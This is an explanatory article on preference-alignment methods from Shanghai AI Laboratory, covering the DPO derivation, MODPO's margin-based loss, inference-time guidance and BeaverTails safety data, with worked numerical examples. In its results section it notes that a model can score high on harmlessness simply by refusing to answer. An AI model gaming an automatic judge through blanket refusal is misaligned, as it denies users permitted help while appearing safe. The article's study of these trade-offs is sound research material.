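# Multi-Objective and Inference-Time Preference Alignment Methods from Shanghai AI Laboratory

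## What problem do these methods address, and who developed them?

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people prefer. The data usually comes from annotators who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. However, an answer may be better in one respect and worse in another. Since 2023, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in China, have published a series of methods for dealing with such conflicts and for steering a large model while it writes, without retraining it.

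In an example from *Safe RLHF* (2023), a user asks an assistant how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and points out the legal risks. The other complies, and is more complete and better structured. Annotators should prefer the compliant answer for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. Recording only one overall preference per pair would lose one of these judgements, so the annotators for *Safe RLHF* ranked the answers on each criterion independently.

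Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even when a request is not extreme. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, described the two goals as often opposed. Anthropic collected separate preference data for each goal and let crowdworkers interpret both terms for themselves. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were far easier to red-team (deliberately provoke into harmful output). Models trained on both sets stayed very helpful and were much less harmful, so the goals conflict on some prompts but are compatible on many others.

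### How a model learns from comparisons

A model $\pi$ gives a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The standard way to align a model with human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers to produce the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the starting point for all later steps. They then sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer. Each choice becomes one item of preference data, which consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "wins") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "loses").

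To turn choices into scores, most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people choose the higher-reward answer more often, though not always:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. The derivation below uses this property.

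A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers train it by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference data, which pushes the score of each preferred answer above that of the rejected one. If half the annotators firmly want the refusal and half firmly want the compliant answer, the two answers get equal rewards, just as they would if every annotator were indifferent. A single reward therefore cannot distinguish disagreement from indifference.

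The last stage of RLHF adjusts the model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the trained model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

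Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. Instead, they usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers from the model being trained, scores them and adjusts the model slightly towards the better ones.

### The link between a reward and its best model

The objective also has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt and write the KL divergence out in full. The quantity to maximise is then

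$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Take $-\beta$ outside the brackets, and move the reward inside the logarithm by using $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution over answers, except that its values need not sum to one. Dividing by their total repairs that. Call the total $Z(x)$ and the repaired distribution $\pi^*$:

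$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With these definitions the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the model $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

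Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives the identity on which the laboratory's two best-known methods rest:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

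For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, complying and refusing, and the reference model gives each half the time. Suppose also that the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, and that $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.86$, and the best model refuses with probability $0.5e/1.86 \approx 0.73$. We can recover the reward of 1 for refusing by adding $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and $\log 1.86 \approx 0.62$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a much weaker restraint, the best model would refuse more than 99.9% of the time.

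For a real prompt $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write, which makes it impractical to calculate. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that for learning from comparisons nobody needs to. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When one substitutes the identity for each of them, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of the model's own probabilities, and from it follows the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

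$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $s_\theta$ is the score that the identity gives an answer once $\pi_\theta$ replaces $\pi^*$ and the constant drops out. The loss is the earlier reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of the reward. Training becomes classification on a fixed set of pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. A naive variant without this weighting can make the model degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues print one sample summary from it that consists almost entirely of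 the word "when".

Expressing rewards this way loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same human choices and have the same best model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such class of rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. The mathematics is exact only at the optimum. A model from a finite training run approximates $\pi^*$, and how well it does so on unfamiliar text has to be tested. In the original experiments on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF.

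Two papers use the identity in opposite directions. *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a combination of several rewards and trains the model that is best for it, using a method called Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from two small models, one tuned on preferences and one untuned, and uses the difference between their log-probabilities as a reward for text that a larger model writes.

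### Several objectives and their weights

Recent evidence counts against handling conflicting goals by training one reward model on all the preference data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on a mixture of the two. The helpfulness models did best on standard tests of helpfulness, but the harmlessness models did best on adversarial tests, which penalise answers that are only superficially helpful. The models learned something useful from each kind of data that they did not learn from the other, and optimising for both at once produced tension within the single model.

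The alternative is to keep the objectives apart for as long as possible, which requires data with separate labels. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provided a large dataset of this kind from Peking University. It contains 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 361,903 pairs of expert comparisons covering helpfulness and harmlessness. The MODPO researchers used it in their safety experiments.

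With one reward per objective, developers can state a priority as a list of preference weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to one, and combine the rewards accordingly:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

As an invented example, suppose the compliant answer to the serial-killer question leads the refusal by 2 points on helpfulness and trails it by 3 on harmlessness. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, its overall lead is $2w - 3(1-w) = 5w - 3$, so it scores higher than the refusal only when $w$ is above 0.6. For a harmless recipe request, both rewards would probably favour the same answer, so the weights would hardly matter.

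Putting $r_{\mathbf{w}}$ into the KL-penalised objective gives one best model for each choice of weights. The aim is to trace the Pareto front, the set of models for which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. A children's education service might pick a model from the cautious end of the front, while a company that tests its own security might want a less cautious one. Using a weighted sum assumes that preferences combine linearly, and Zhou and colleagues list among MODPO's limitations that real preferences may not. For instance, fixed weights poorly express the view that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a dangerous answer.

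Before MODPO, most work on this problem reused the RLHF pipeline. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains a reward model for each objective, assigns each reward a fixed weight, and runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Each new set of weights requires a new run. As in ordinary RLHF, each run needs several models in memory, constant sampling and careful tuning. Conflicting rewards also tend to make training less stable.

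Zhou and colleagues measured training time on models with 7 billion parameters. One MORLHF run took 13.8 GPU hours on their safety task, compared with 4.0 for MODPO. On a task of writing long answers to questions using reference passages, the figures were 34.0 and 9.4. Their safety experiments used six settings of the weights, in steps of 0.2, so a full MORLHF front takes roughly 83 GPU hours. That is modest at this scale, but the total grows quickly with larger models and with more objectives. The same steps of 0.2 give 21 combinations of weights for three objectives and 56 for four.

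### Reasons to leave a large model frozen

A loss that takes less compute still requires training the large model, which takes hardware, engineering effort and access to the model's weights. Customers of a commercial service do not have that access. The training must also be repeated whenever the target changes. People's values differ, and Zhou and colleagues argue in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that training a large model for each person's preferences is close to impossible. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* that repeated retraining is a slow way to keep up with new data and requirements.

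The other option is to keep the large model frozen and guide it as it generates text. The signal used to guide one model can then guide others too. The simplest such method is best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This wastes computation because the model finishes every answer, even those that open badly.

Guiding a model before it finishes an answer requires judging incomplete text, but an ordinary reward model scores only finished answers. The method therefore needs a value function, which uses an unfinished answer to estimate the reward that the finished one will get. According to Zhou and colleagues, training a value function from scratch can be as hard as fine-tuning the large model. Weak-to-strong search avoids this by deriving its estimate from the two small models. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*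 (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reintroduced trained value functions to complement this approach. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) focused on making them more accurate.

Keeping a large model frozen reduces training but adds computation each time the model is used. In Integrated Value Guidance, the large model, a small tuned model and its untuned counterpart all run for each new token, and a separate value function scores the candidates at regular intervals. Test-Time Preference Optimization has the large model write several answers, then criticise and rewrite them, possibly over several rounds. A developer who serves the same preferences to millions of users may find it cheaper to train once, while inference-time guidance suits preferences that vary by user or change often, and models whose weights the developer cannot access.

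### The laboratory and its papers

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is the first affiliation listed on all five papers. The MODPO paper acknowledges funding from the National Key R&D Program of China and from a Shanghai postdoctoral scheme that supported Chao Yang.

The first three papers come from one group. Zhanhui Zhou is the first author of the papers on MODPO and weak-to-strong search, and contributed equally with Zhixuan Liu to Integrated Value Guidance. Chao Yang and Yu Qiao co-wrote all three, and Jie Liu co-wrote the first two. Jing Shao worked on MODPO and is a corresponding author of *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, the most recent of the five papers. Test-Time Preference Optimization has a separate set of authors. Three different people named Liu (Jie, Zhixuan and Zhenhua) are leading authors on these papers, so citations by surname are easy to confuse.

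- October 2023: MODPO extends DPO to several objectives. Zhanhui Zhou and Jie Liu contributed equally, and Liu also belonged to the Multimedia Laboratory of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, as did Xiangyu Yue. Jing Shao, Chao Yang, Wanli Ouyang and Yu Qiao were at the Shanghai laboratory. The preprint also names Yu Liu of SenseTime Research, whom the published version omits. That version, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2024), appeared in August 2024 in the Findings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), held in Bangkok.
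- May 2024: Weak-to-strong search steers a large frozen model with two small ones. All six authors (Zhanhui Zhou, Zhixuan Liu, Jie Liu, Zhichen Dong, Chao Yang and Yu Qiao) give the laboratory as their only affiliation.
- September 2024: Integrated Value Guidance combines the signal from a tuned and untuned pair with a trained value function. Zhixuan Liu, also of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Zhanhui Zhou wrote it with Yuanfu Wang, Chao Yang and Yu Qiao.
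- January 2025: Test-Time Preference Optimization replaces numerical guidance with written criticism that the model applies to its own drafts. Yafu Li, Xuyang Hu and Xiaoye Qu of the laboratory worked with Linjie Li and with Yu Cheng of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.
- March 2025: Iterative Value Refinement, the method in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, retrains a value function on answers that its own earlier version helped to produce. Zhenhua Liu, Lijun Li and Ruizhe Chen contributed equally, in a team that joined the laboratory with Soochow, Zhejiang and Fudan universities. The ACL version of *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2026) appeared among the long papers of the July 2026 meeting in San Diego.

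## How does MODPO train for several objectives without reinforcement learning?

MODPO trains for the same weighted reward as MORLHF, but uses the identity behind DPO instead of reinforcement learning. It needs pairs of answers that people have compared on one objective, and it trains the language model on those pairs. The loss includes the other objectives as fixed scores for the same answers.

### Deriving the loss

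Suppose there are $n$ objectives with true rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and preference weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The identity holds for any reward, so it also holds for the weighted sum. Write $\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}$ for the best model under these weights:

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The total $Z(x)$, known as the partition function, is still impractical to calculate, but comparisons remove it, as in DPO. Pick one objective $k$ that has preference data, and call its dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$. In the safety experiments $k$ is helpfulness, and harmlessness is the only other objective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels in $\mathcal{D}_k$ depend on $r_k$ alone:

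$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

The weighted sum does not appear here yet. To bring it in, solve the first equation for $r_k$ by moving the other rewards to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

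Now substitute this expression for both rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. The two answers share a prompt, so the term $\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. With $s^*(x,y)$ as shorthand for $\beta \log \big(\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, what remains is

$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{s^*(x,y_1) - s^*(x,y_2) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big)}{w_k}\right)$$

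This links the helpfulness labels to the model that is best for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Two of its ingredients are unknown. The model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of $\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}$, and estimates $\hat r_i$ take the place of the other true rewards. Choosing the model that makes the observed labels most likely then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - m\Big)\right)\right], \qquad m = \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\big(\hat r_i(x,y_w) - \hat r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

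The score $s_\theta$ is the same as in the DPO loss. The $w$ in $y_w$ stands for "wins", not a weight. When $w_k = 1$ and every other weight is zero, the formula is the DPO loss.

### The margin and the factor 1/w_k

The margin $m$ measures how much better the preferred answer is on all the other objectives, each counted at its weight. If the answer that annotators found more helpful is also safer, the margin is positive, and the loss becomes small only after the model's score gap between the two answers exceeds it. If the more helpful answer is less safe, the margin is negative, and the loss may be small before the model has learned anything from the pair.

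The factor $1/w_k$ corrects the scale. The gap $s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$ represents the difference in the weighted total. Subtracting the margin leaves $w_k$ times the difference in helpfulness, but the annotators' choices reflect the full, unweighted difference, so the remainder must be divided by $w_k$ before the two are compared. Without the division, training would produce a model that gives objective $k$ a weight of 1, regardless of the weight the developer chose.

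Dividing by $w_k$ also magnifies the gradient when the weight is small. In the question-answering experiments, Zhou and colleagues went as low as $w_k = 0.1$, which multiplies the number inside the sigmoid by ten. The loss is undefined at $w_k = 0$, as expected, since helpfulness labels cannot be used to train a model that is supposed to ignore helpfulness. The model at that end of the front must be obtained another way.

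### A worked example

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair in which the preferred answer is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 3 on harmlessness. The best model changes the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, relative to the reference model, by

$$\frac{w_{\text{help}} \times 1 - w_{\text{harm}} \times 3}{\beta}$$

At equal weights this is $(0.5 - 1.5)/0.1 = -10$, so the best model's ratio of harmful-answer to safe-answer probability is about 22,000 times lower than the starting model's. At $w_{\text{help}} = 0.8$ the change is $+2$, and the ratio is about seven times higher. The two objectives cancel at $w_{\text{help}} = 0.75$, whatever the value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the changes at other weights smaller. With $\beta = 0.5$, the other value in the safety experiments, the change at equal weights is only $-2$.

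At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both scores $s_\theta$ are zero. At equal weights, the margin is $0.5 \times (-3) = -1.5$ and the number inside the sigmoid is $2 \times (0 + 1.5) = 3$. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(3)$, or about 0.05, so training barely pushes the model toward the harmful answer. If the preferred answer were safer by 3 instead, the number inside the sigmoid would be $-3$ and the loss about 3.05.

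However, even a weak push towards the harmful answer moves the model in the wrong direction, since the best model should move strongly towards the safe one. Each preference label can only raise the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the model moves towards safety because the labels disagree. With a helpfulness lead of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 73% of annotators choose the harmful answer and 27% choose the safe one. When the label favours the safe answer, the margin is $+1.5$ and the loss is 3.05.

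We can measure each label's push by how fast the loss falls as the score gap widens, which is $\frac{1}{w_k}\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the number inside the sigmoid. The push is about 0.09 for each label favouring the harmful answer and about 1.9 for each label favouring the safe one. Over 100 labels, the totals are roughly 7 and 51, so the model moves towards the safe answer. The pushes balance once the log-probability ratio has fallen by exactly 10.

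If a dataset has only one label for each pair, the opposing labels have to come from similar pairs, and the model has to generalise between them. If every annotator always chose the more helpful answer, however unsafe, the loss would have no finite minimiser. Training would keep pushing the model towards harmful answers, though very weakly wherever the margin is large and negative.

### Two training stages

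In the first stage, developers obtain the margin reward models, the estimates $\hat r_i$ for every objective except $k$. They can train these models on the corresponding datasets or use existing models. In the second stage, they choose a set of weights, train a language model on $\mathcal{D}_k$ with the MODPO loss, and repeat with the next set of weights. The reward models stay the same throughout, so developers complete the first stage only once, however many language models they train. The second stage doesn't sample new answers and, unlike PPO, doesn't use a value function.

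In their experiments on long answers to questions, Zhou and colleagues reused three public reward models, which penalise irrelevant material, factual errors and missing information respectively. The relevance and factuality models score each clause $+1$ if they detect no error and $-1$ if they detect one. The completeness model gives a continuous score for the whole answer. These scores differ a good deal from a reward learned from overall preferences, but MODPO can still use them because its loss only requires rewards to be numbers that can be subtracted.

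The MODPO loss adds two lines of code to a DPO implementation. The first multiplies the difference in margin rewards between the preferred and rejected answers by the weights. The second subtracts the result from the usual DPO quantity and divides by $w_k$. The rest of the DPO training program can stay the same. The reference code from Zhou, Liu and colleagues includes a script for the safety experiments and another that balances human preference against length in summaries of long texts.

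### A language model as the margin reward

For the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues had to train the harmlessness reward themselves. They could have put a small scoring layer on top of the reference model, as they did for the MORLHF baseline. Instead, they trained a second language model, $\pi_{\text{harm}}$, on the harmlessness preferences, and read a reward from its probabilities:

$$\hat r_{\text{harm}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{harm}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

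DPO training learns this reward implicitly, so the first stage of MODPO is an ordinary DPO run. That run also produces the harmlessness-tuned model, which is the end of the Pareto front where the helpfulness weight is zero. The MODPO loss cannot train a model for that weight.

Zhou and colleagues describe the harmlessness-tuned model as safeguarding the later training on helpfulness data. A little algebra shows how. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness, put the formula for $\hat r_{\text{harm}}$ into the MODPO loss, and collect the logarithms. Each answer's contribution to the number inside the sigmoid becomes

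$$\frac{\beta}{w}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,w}\; \pi_{\text{harm}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-w}\big)\Big]$$

This is a DPO score with $\beta/w$ in place of $\beta$ and a blend of the original and harmlessness-tuned models as the reference. The blended probabilities do not sum to one, but the correction depends only on the prompt and cancels. In this setting, MODPO is therefore equivalent to DPO on helpfulness data with a safer reference model. Lowering $w$ moves the reference closer to the harmlessness-tuned model and raises the penalty for deviating from the reference. At $w = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the blend is four parts harmlessness-tuned to one part original, and the effective penalty is 0.5.

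The margin could instead come from the helpfulness data, with the harmlessness data left for the second stage, or from a separate scoring layer. Zhou and colleagues tried three combinations of these choices, and none was better than the others across the whole front. MODPO does not depend on the language-model version, which is convenient because it provides an extra model.

### Why subtracting a margin loses no generality

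MODPO forces the helpfulness reward into the form "model score minus margin", which can represent any reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. If the form excluded the true reward, no amount of data would lead to the right model. Rafailov and colleagues had already proved that the DPO form, which has no margin, is this general, and Zhou and colleagues extend the proof in a few lines.

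Take any reward $r$ and any function $g$ of the prompt and answer. Their sum, $r + g$, is also a reward, so it has a best model $\pi_{r+g}$, and the identity applies to it:

$$r(x,y) + g(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{r+g}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{r+g}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - g(x,y)$$

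The left-hand side differs from $r$ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so it predicts the same human choices and has the same best model. The right-hand side has the required form. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$, and $g$ with the weighted sum of the other rewards divided by $w_k$, gives the expression inside the MODPO loss.

The proof works for any function $g$, including a wrong one. If the harmlessness reward model is badly mistaken, some language model will still fit the helpfulness labels perfectly with the mistaken margin in place, and it will be the best model for a weighted sum that contains the mistake. A low training loss therefore does not show that the margin is correct. At equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 in the estimated harmlessness difference shifts the target log-probability ratio by 2.5, which changes the relative odds of the two answers by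 a factor of about 12.

### Objectives without preference data

MODPO requires preference data for at least one objective. Sometimes there is none, for example when every objective is an automatic check for errors. Zhou and colleagues then create a preference dataset by sampling pairs of answers from the reference model and randomly labeling one answer in each pair as preferred.

Coin-flip labels favour no answer over any other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they correspond to a reward that depends only on the prompt, and adding such a reward to another leaves its best model unchanged. The random labels can therefore play the part of objective $k$, while the real reward $r$ goes into the margin. Both get a weight of 1:

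$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

To see why this works, suppose one answer's reward is 2 points higher than the other's. At the start, a label favouring the better answer puts $-2$ inside the sigmoid and pushes the model towards that answer with strength 0.88, while a label favouring the worse answer puts $+2$ there and pushes the other way with strength 0.12. Both labels are equally common, so the model moves towards the better answer. The pushes become equal when the gap between the model's scores reaches 2, so it stops there, at the gap the best model for $r$ should have.

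To train for several objectives, MODPO puts the weighted sum of all the rewards into the margin. Zhou and colleagues did this in an experiment on relevance, factuality and completeness, after randomising the labels in an existing preference dataset. They note that the resulting loss is a variant of other researchers' concurrent methods, which train a model by regression on reward differences. Because the randomised labels carry no information, the trained model can be no better than the reward models used in the margin.

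### What the equivalence with MORLHF assumes

Zhou and colleagues state that MODPO is guaranteed to produce the same optimal models as MORLHF. The algebra supports this for ideal solutions, but actual training runs only approximate those solutions, and the two methods can have different errors.

The first requirement is accurate margin rewards. MORLHF also relies on learned reward models, so both methods suffer if the harmlessness estimate is wrong. The safety experiments use a language model as the margin reward model, which may introduce errors of its own. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow without limit during training and generalise worse than separate reward models to unfamiliar text. Poor generalisation should be a mild problem in the safety experiments, because the helpfulness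 and harmlessness datasets contain the same pairs of answers and differ only in their labels. Reward growth could matter more, since the margin model scores pairs that it has already trained on and may exaggerate the differences between them.

The labels in $\mathcal{D}_k$ also have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a single hidden score. This makes the log-odds of people's choices add up. If answer A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2. Real annotators may be less consistent, and may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats such inconsistency as a separate source of error and measures it with a quantity called triangle-curl. A larger language model cannot remove this error, because there are no underlying scores for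 it to learn. The requirement applies only to objective $k$, since the other objectives can get their rewards from rules or classifiers.

Data coverage matters because MODPO trains on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers during training and the reward models score them. A model trained with MODPO can fit the pairs in $\mathcal{D}_k$ while giving high probability to bad answers that no pair contains. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) discusses a published counterexample of this kind for DPO, in which the learned reward is close to the true one but the corresponding model has drifted far from the reference.

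Finally, the model must be able to reach the optimum. The derivation assumes that training can set each answer's probability freely. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the reward closest to the true one among those the network can represent. DPO and RLHF give the same result if the true reward is among them. Otherwise, the measure of closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

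They illustrate this with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If most of the data compares the first answer with the third, DPO raises the parameter to favour the first. The second answer has the highest reward but becomes less likely, so the average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited data that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and a starting model that gives every answer the same probability. An ideal RLHF solution, by contrast, never lowers the average reward.

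DPO is the special case of MODPO in which objective $k$ has all the weight, so MODPO can fail in the same way. For other weights, the network has to be able to represent the weighted sum. In the MODPO experiments, Zhou and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. This narrows what the network can represent. They also used LoRA for MORLHF, which makes the comparison fair but does not bring either method closer to the theoretical optimum.

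Yang and colleagues argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the best model also gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. The KL penalty then keeps the best model favouring that answer too, and DPO's gradient fades before the model being trained comes to favour the preferred one. This matters to a developer who wants the preferred answer to be the more probable one every time, but the derivation above does not need the condition. The partition function cancels no matter which answer the best model favours, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would favour the rejected answer too. In MODPO the condition often fails by design. In the worked example at equal weights, the best model is supposed to shift away from the answer that annotators found more helpful.

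### Weights depend on the scales of the rewards

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies, so equal weights don't necessarily give objectives equal importance. In the worked example, the break-even weight on helpfulness was 0.75. If the harmlessness rewards were doubled, with the underlying judgements unchanged, the difference of 3 would become 6 and the break-even weight would rise to $6/7$, or about 0.86. A developer who kept the weight at 0.8 would then get a model that avoids the harmful answer instead of favouring it.

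When rewards are learned from comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model sets their scale by how consistently annotators choose. If annotators agree more about harm than about helpfulness, harmlessness rewards will vary more and dominate at equal weights. But annotators can agree almost unanimously on a difference that matters little, such as one answer being slightly ruder than another.

Rule-based rewards lack even this anchor. The $+1$ and $-1$ for each clause in the question-answering experiments could as easily have been $+10$ and $-10$. Adding such scores over a whole answer also makes their range grow with the answer's length. A weight of 0.4 in those experiments therefore has no fixed relation to a weight of 0.4 in the safety experiments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers who know what balance they want can tune the weights, which means training a few models and choosing among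 them by how they behave.

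## How well did MODPO balance helpfulness and harmlessness?

In 2023 and 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks: answering provocative questions, where helpfulness competes with harmlessness, and writing long answers from reference passages. All the models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Overall, MODPO did at least as well as MORLHF and took less than a third of the training time. But every score came from an automatic judge, and a model can score high on harmlessness by refusing to answer.

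### How BeaverTails defines the two goals

The safety experiments used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, with about 8,000 for training, 1,500 for development and 500 for testing. Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails by sampling several answers to each red-team prompt from Alpaca-7B, a model with weak safety training. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

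Under the guidelines, annotators had to ignore law and morality when judging helpfulness, so if someone asked for a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan ranked as more helpful. For harmlessness, every safe answer ranked above every unsafe one, and safe answers that gave advice, facts or legal information ranked above bare refusals.

Annotators found these judgements difficult. At first they assessed safety and ranked the answers in a single step, but disagreed so much that a large share of the rankings was unusable. Splitting the work into two stages raised agreement by about 15%. In the full dataset, annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so both sets of preference labels are noisy. Ji and colleagues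 acknowledge that their 70 annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

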